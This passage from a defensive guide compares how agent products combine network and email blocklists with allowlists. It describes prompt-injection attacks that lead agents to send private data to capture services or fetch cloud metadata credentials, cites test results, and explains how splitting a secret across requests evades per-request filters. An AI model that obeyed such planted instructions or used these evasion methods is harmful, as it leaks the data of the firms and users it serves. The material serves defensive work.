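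A blocklist is useful for making exceptions to a ready-made allowlist. GitLab's recommended list includes gist.github.com, where anyone with a GitHub account can publish text. A firm that turned on the list to install software could block that host and keep the rest. In GitHub's automated agent jobs, a developer can allow all the usual sources for a programming language with one word, such as "python". GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a "blocked" field that removes hosts and all their subdomains from the allowed set.

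A blocklist entry also guards against later mistakes in the allowlist. Suppose a firm has blocked request-capture services such as webhook.site, which Antigravity allowed by default. If the blocklist overrides the allowlist, agents still can't send data to one of these services after a colleague allows it by mistake.

A blocklist is still useful when software asks the user about destinations missing from the allowlist instead of refusing them. Claude Code, for example, checks its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first match. The user never sees a prompt for a denied site, so they can't approve it in a hurry.

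### Which list wins in each product

In Claude Code, a denied domain stays blocked even if it is also on the allowlist. Claude Code applies deny entries from every settings file, including individual developers' files, even when an administrator has set it to ignore developers' allow entries. This is safe because adding a deny entry can never let the agent send data anywhere new. A developer could block a host that their own work needs, but they would notice.

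GitLab Duo also combines projects' deny entries with the administrator's. GitLab's instructions don't specify which list takes precedence when a host matches both. Its sandbox uses Anthropic's runtime, which suggests that the deny list takes precedence there too, but an administrator should test this by putting a harmless host on both lists. Each list holds at most 500 domains, which is enough for hand-picked exceptions but far too few for a phishing feed.

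For email, sample code from Nylas checks a list of denied addresses first, then the exact allowed addresses, then the allowed domains. Nylas says the denylist must take precedence because it is the stricter rule. The order matters because moving the denylist check to the end would let the agent email denied addresses at allowed domains.

Other products settle conflicts differently:

- Docker's sandboxes, as documented in March 2026, followed the most specific entry. A block on share.ledger.example would override permission for *.ledger.example, as it should. But if someone blocked *.ledger.example in an emergency, an older entry permitting api.ledger.example would stay in force. According to Docker's *sbx policy deny*, the newer version lets deny win.
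- Treasure AI Studio, a platform for business agents, reads its rules from the top and stops at the first match. Treasure AI's *Network policy* warns that a broad permission placed above a narrow block makes the block unreachable.
- E2B, which also rents out sandboxes, lets allow win. E2B's *Internet access* explains that users who filter by domain must first deny all other traffic, so if deny won, nothing would get through. But the deny list accepts only numerical addresses, so a user can't take one subdomain out of a wildcard and has to list the wanted subdomains instead.

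The names of these modes can also be misleading. The March version of Docker's manual used "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for one that permits only listed destinations. An administrator should check what happens to an unlisted destination before relying on either name.

### Address ranges that stay the same

A blocklist can still help when attackers can't add to the set of destinations it forbids. A list of attackers' servers is never complete because they can always add another, but they can't create a private address outside the ranges that internet standards reserve for private networks. Three blocklist entries cover the main ones: 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so the ranges hold 2²⁴, 2²⁰ and 2¹⁶ addresses, or 17,891,328 in total.

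Docker's March default blocked these three ranges, along with addresses that lead back to the machine itself and "link-local" addresses, which work only on the local network. On many clouds, one link-local address, 169.254.169.254, belongs to the metadata service, which provides a rented server with information about itself and may include temporary credentials. An agent misled by an attacker could fetch those credentials and send them out by another route. isorun's *Network filtering* gives an example of a sandbox that can reach the whole internet except this address and metadata.google.internal, the hostname of Google's metadata service.

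Blocking numerical addresses can help even a firm with a strict allowlist, because the allowlist contains host names. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain that is still on the allowlist and points it at the private address 10.0.0.8, a blocklist that includes that address can stop the request.

To catch this, the software has to check the address after looking up the name. The older Docker version skipped that check for hosts the user had explicitly allowed, to save time. The newer version checks both the name and the address, and blocks the connection if either is denied. If another proxy does the lookup, Docker checks only the name. Vercel, a web-hosting company with its own sandboxes, also gives denied ranges precedence.

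When the blocklist overrides the allowlist, it is awkward to give the agent access to one machine inside a blocked range. Suppose the firm moved its customer database to 10.0.5.20. Adding that address to the allowlist wouldn't work, because all of 10.0.0.0/8 is blocked. The firm would have to replace that block with 24 smaller ones that together cover everything in the range except the database. It would be much simpler to use a narrow tool that runs outside the sandbox and updates the database for the agent.

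### People who should not get automated mail

Some blocklist entries record an obligation rather than guard against attackers. When a customer opts out of marketing mail, the law in many countries requires the firm to stop sending it. The customer's address may still belong on the allowlist because the firm has to send invoices. The firm therefore needs a blocklist, called a suppression list, that stops only marketing mail to people who have opted out. The firm can keep this list complete because it receives the opt-outs itself.

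Nylas recommends blocking executive and press addresses that must never receive automated mail, even when the agent may write to everyone else at the company. The allowlist can then contain the company's whole domain, and the blocklist just the exceptions. Nylas's server-side rules can refer to a separate list of blocked domains or addresses. Nylas points out that this lets a customer-service employee add an opt-out without editing the rule or asking a programmer.

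Mistakes in matching are more dangerous on a blocklist than on an allowlist. If an address appears in an unexpected form and matches neither list, the allowlist refuses the message, but a blocklist applied to a permitted domain lets it through. For example, many mail systems deliver press+news@firm.example to press@firm.example, so an exact block on the second address misses the first. Similarly, a block on the chief executive's address misses a message to all-staff@firm.example, which the chief executive also receives. The software should resolve aliases and replace groups with their members before it checks the blocklist.

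The firm should let a supplier's allowlist entry expire with the contract but keep a customer's opt-out after the customer leaves. If it deletes the opt-out, a later import could add the address back, and the marketing mail would start again.

### Withdrawing a service from every agent

Suppose Lena Ortiz phones to say that an intruder has been reading her company's mail. The firm now has several agents. One may write to Lena's exact address, another to anyone at supplier.example, and a third may call the supplier's API. Finding and removing all these allowlist entries takes time, and the firm may miss one. If deny rules override allow rules everywhere, the firm can add supplier.example and its subdomains to a central blocklist for email and another for web traffic, and clean up the allowlists later.

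How quickly a new blocking rule takes effect depends on the product. Nylas applies outbound blocking rules across an entire application, so one new rule covers every agent account that sends through it. Docker can apply a rule to all the sandboxes on one machine. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most changes, including new permission rules, to sessions already running. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the current central settings, so a laptop that has been offline doesn't start work with the old list.

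Administrators should rehearse blocking a destination in an emergency, because the tools' rules can cause delays or mistakes. Docker's command won't add a local deny rule if the same scope already contains an allow rule for that host, so the administrator has to remove the allow rule first. E2B can change the rules of a running sandbox, but each update replaces the whole set, so sending only the change deletes all the other restrictions.

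A new rule may not close connections that are already open. If a proxy checks the host name only when a script opens a tunnel, an upload in progress can continue. The firm should restart any agent that may be connected to the withdrawn service. It should also find out what the agents have already sent there, because a block can't retrieve that data.

Sometimes the compromised part is a connector, as with postmark-mcp, which added a hidden recipient to every email. An administrator can put an MCP server on Claude Code's denylist, which overrides the allowlist and applies even to servers the administrator installed. If nobody knows which part is at fault, the firm can stop all sending. Nylas recommends a kill switch, a single setting outside the agent's program that the software checks before each send. It estimates that an operator can use it to stop outgoing mail in under 10 seconds, while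 the agent keeps reading incoming mail.

### Blocked attempts as alarms

An allowlist refuses every unlisted destination, but most refusals are harmless, such as when an email goes to a new customer whom nobody has added. A blocklist can mark the refusals that need immediate attention. For example, the office assistant has no reason to contact a request-capture service, so if it tries, someone has probably planted instructions in what it read. The firm can send an alert for that attempt and review the other refusals weekly.

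An agent's answers may give no sign that it has been attacked. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically opens web addresses to preview them. Planted instructions led the agent to make an unintended request about 89% of the time, while its answer to the user looked harmless. Checks that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Outgoing traffic was a much better signal, with no false alarms in the runs without an attack.

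A firm can't expect a signal this clear. The researchers knew which requests their attack had caused, but a firm has to pick suspicious requests out of ordinary traffic. A blocklist hit helps, although it can be a false alarm, for instance when a developer uses a capture service for testing. A firm can reduce false alarms by applying the alert only to agents that aren't used for such testing.

The destination is also harder to disguise than the data. The researchers split a secret across several requests so that no single request looked suspicious. This made the attack less reliable, reducing one measure of leakage by 73%, but it could evade a filter that inspects each request separately. A destination check would still refuse every request sent to a blocked host.

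After an alert, the software should pause the agent, because the text that misled it is still in its context and it may try another host that isn't on the blocklist. Stopping the agent every time it breaks any rule would leave many tasks unfinished, as in the test by Summers and colleagues, but attempts to reach a capture service should be much rarer than other violations.

To investigate, the firm needs to know which rule blocked the request. Nylas records the recipients it checked, the rules that matched and whether it blocked the send. Docker's log also names the matching rule. A log with no alarms doesn't prove that nothing happened, because an attacker's request to a new server that matches a permitted wildcard wouldn't trigger one.

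### Agents that browse the open web

The firm's supplier-research agent has to open sites that nobody can name in advance, so it can't work from a short list of hosts. Makers of such agents mostly start with open access and remove the dangerous parts.

A blocklist still helps to screen out sites with a known bad reputation. Before Claude Code's web-fetching tool opens a page, it sends the host name to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. An administrator can turn this check off if the firm's network blocks traffic to Anthropic, and the tool will then try any URL. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, does the same job for people. Neither list is much help against a server that an attacker has just set up to target one firm.

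Many office web filters can also block whole categories of site, such as file sharing or web mail. This blocks services that an attacker could use to receive data without running a server, but not an ordinary-looking site that the attacker controls. The filter could block every site not yet categorized, but then the agent might be unable to open the website of a small new supplier that the firm wants it to find.

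OpenAI checks whether the exact URL was already public before the agent tried to open it, instead of relying on a list of trusted sites. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why such a list isn't enough: many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

The software keeps an index of URLs that a crawler has seen on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When the agent tries to open a page automatically, the software looks up the URL in the index and loads the page if it is there. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation.

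Suppose an injected instruction tells the research agent to open attacker.example/collect?data= followed by the price the firm pays for paper. The crawler has probably never encountered that URL, because the price was private, so the page doesn't load automatically. OpenAI's check needs no information about the site's owner, whereas a blocklist would have needed an entry for attacker.example.

The index is in effect an allowlist of complete URLs. A machine compiles it, so it is large enough for general browsing. Matching complete URLs also stops an agent from sending out a secret by writing it into a permitted site's URL, which a host allowlist would let through. The index will sometimes block harmless pages, such as one published an hour ago or the results of a search on a supplier's own site, because nobody may have linked to those exact URLs before.

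OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself when it fetches something. A public page can still contain false information or an injected instruction, and the check doesn't cover data the agent sends in other ways, such as by filling in a form. The choice of page can also reveal a little. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that leaked about one character per page opened.

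The warning has the usual weakness of approval prompts, but it shows the user the specific information about to be sent. A user who sees the firm's paper price there is much more likely to decide correctly than one who sees only an unfamiliar domain. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this URL check Safe Url and says it should detect when information from the conversation is about to go to an outside party. The software then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI also uses Safe Url in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

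### Keeping private data away from the browser

These checks matter less if the browsing agent has nothing private to send, so the firm gives supplier research to a separate agent. That agent's sandbox should have no access to the mailbox, the customer database or any saved logins. An attacker who takes over the agent can make it contact any server, but it can only send what it was given or found on the public web.

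GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* similarly compares the company's own kinds of agent. In the best-protected kind, sandboxing and limits on tools and access remove at least one part of the lethal trifecta. Where all three parts are present, security depends mainly on people approving the agent's actions.

The instructions given to the research agent can break the separation. If the mail assistant writes them, malicious instructions in an email could lead it to include part of the contract, which the research agent could then put into a web search. It is safer to have an employee write the request, or to use a form that accepts only a few choices, such as the product and the delivery region. The request will still reveal some information, such as the firm's search for a new paper supplier, so the employee should leave out names and prices that the search doesn't need.

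An instruction planted on a web page could also end up in the research agent's report, and the mail assistant might follow it. Even then, the assistant's own short allowlist limits where it can send the contract.

The firm also has to keep the two agents' network rules apart. Docker combines the allow rules of every policy that applies to a sandbox. If someone selects both the Open policy and the stricter Balanced one, the sandbox can reach every destination except those blocked by a deny rule. Adding the Balanced policy therefore wouldn't protect a mail assistant that already had the Open one.

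For the research agent, the most important blocklist entries are the private address ranges. Without them, an injected instruction could direct the agent to the firm's internal file server, and the agent would then have both private data and a way to send it anywhere on the internet.
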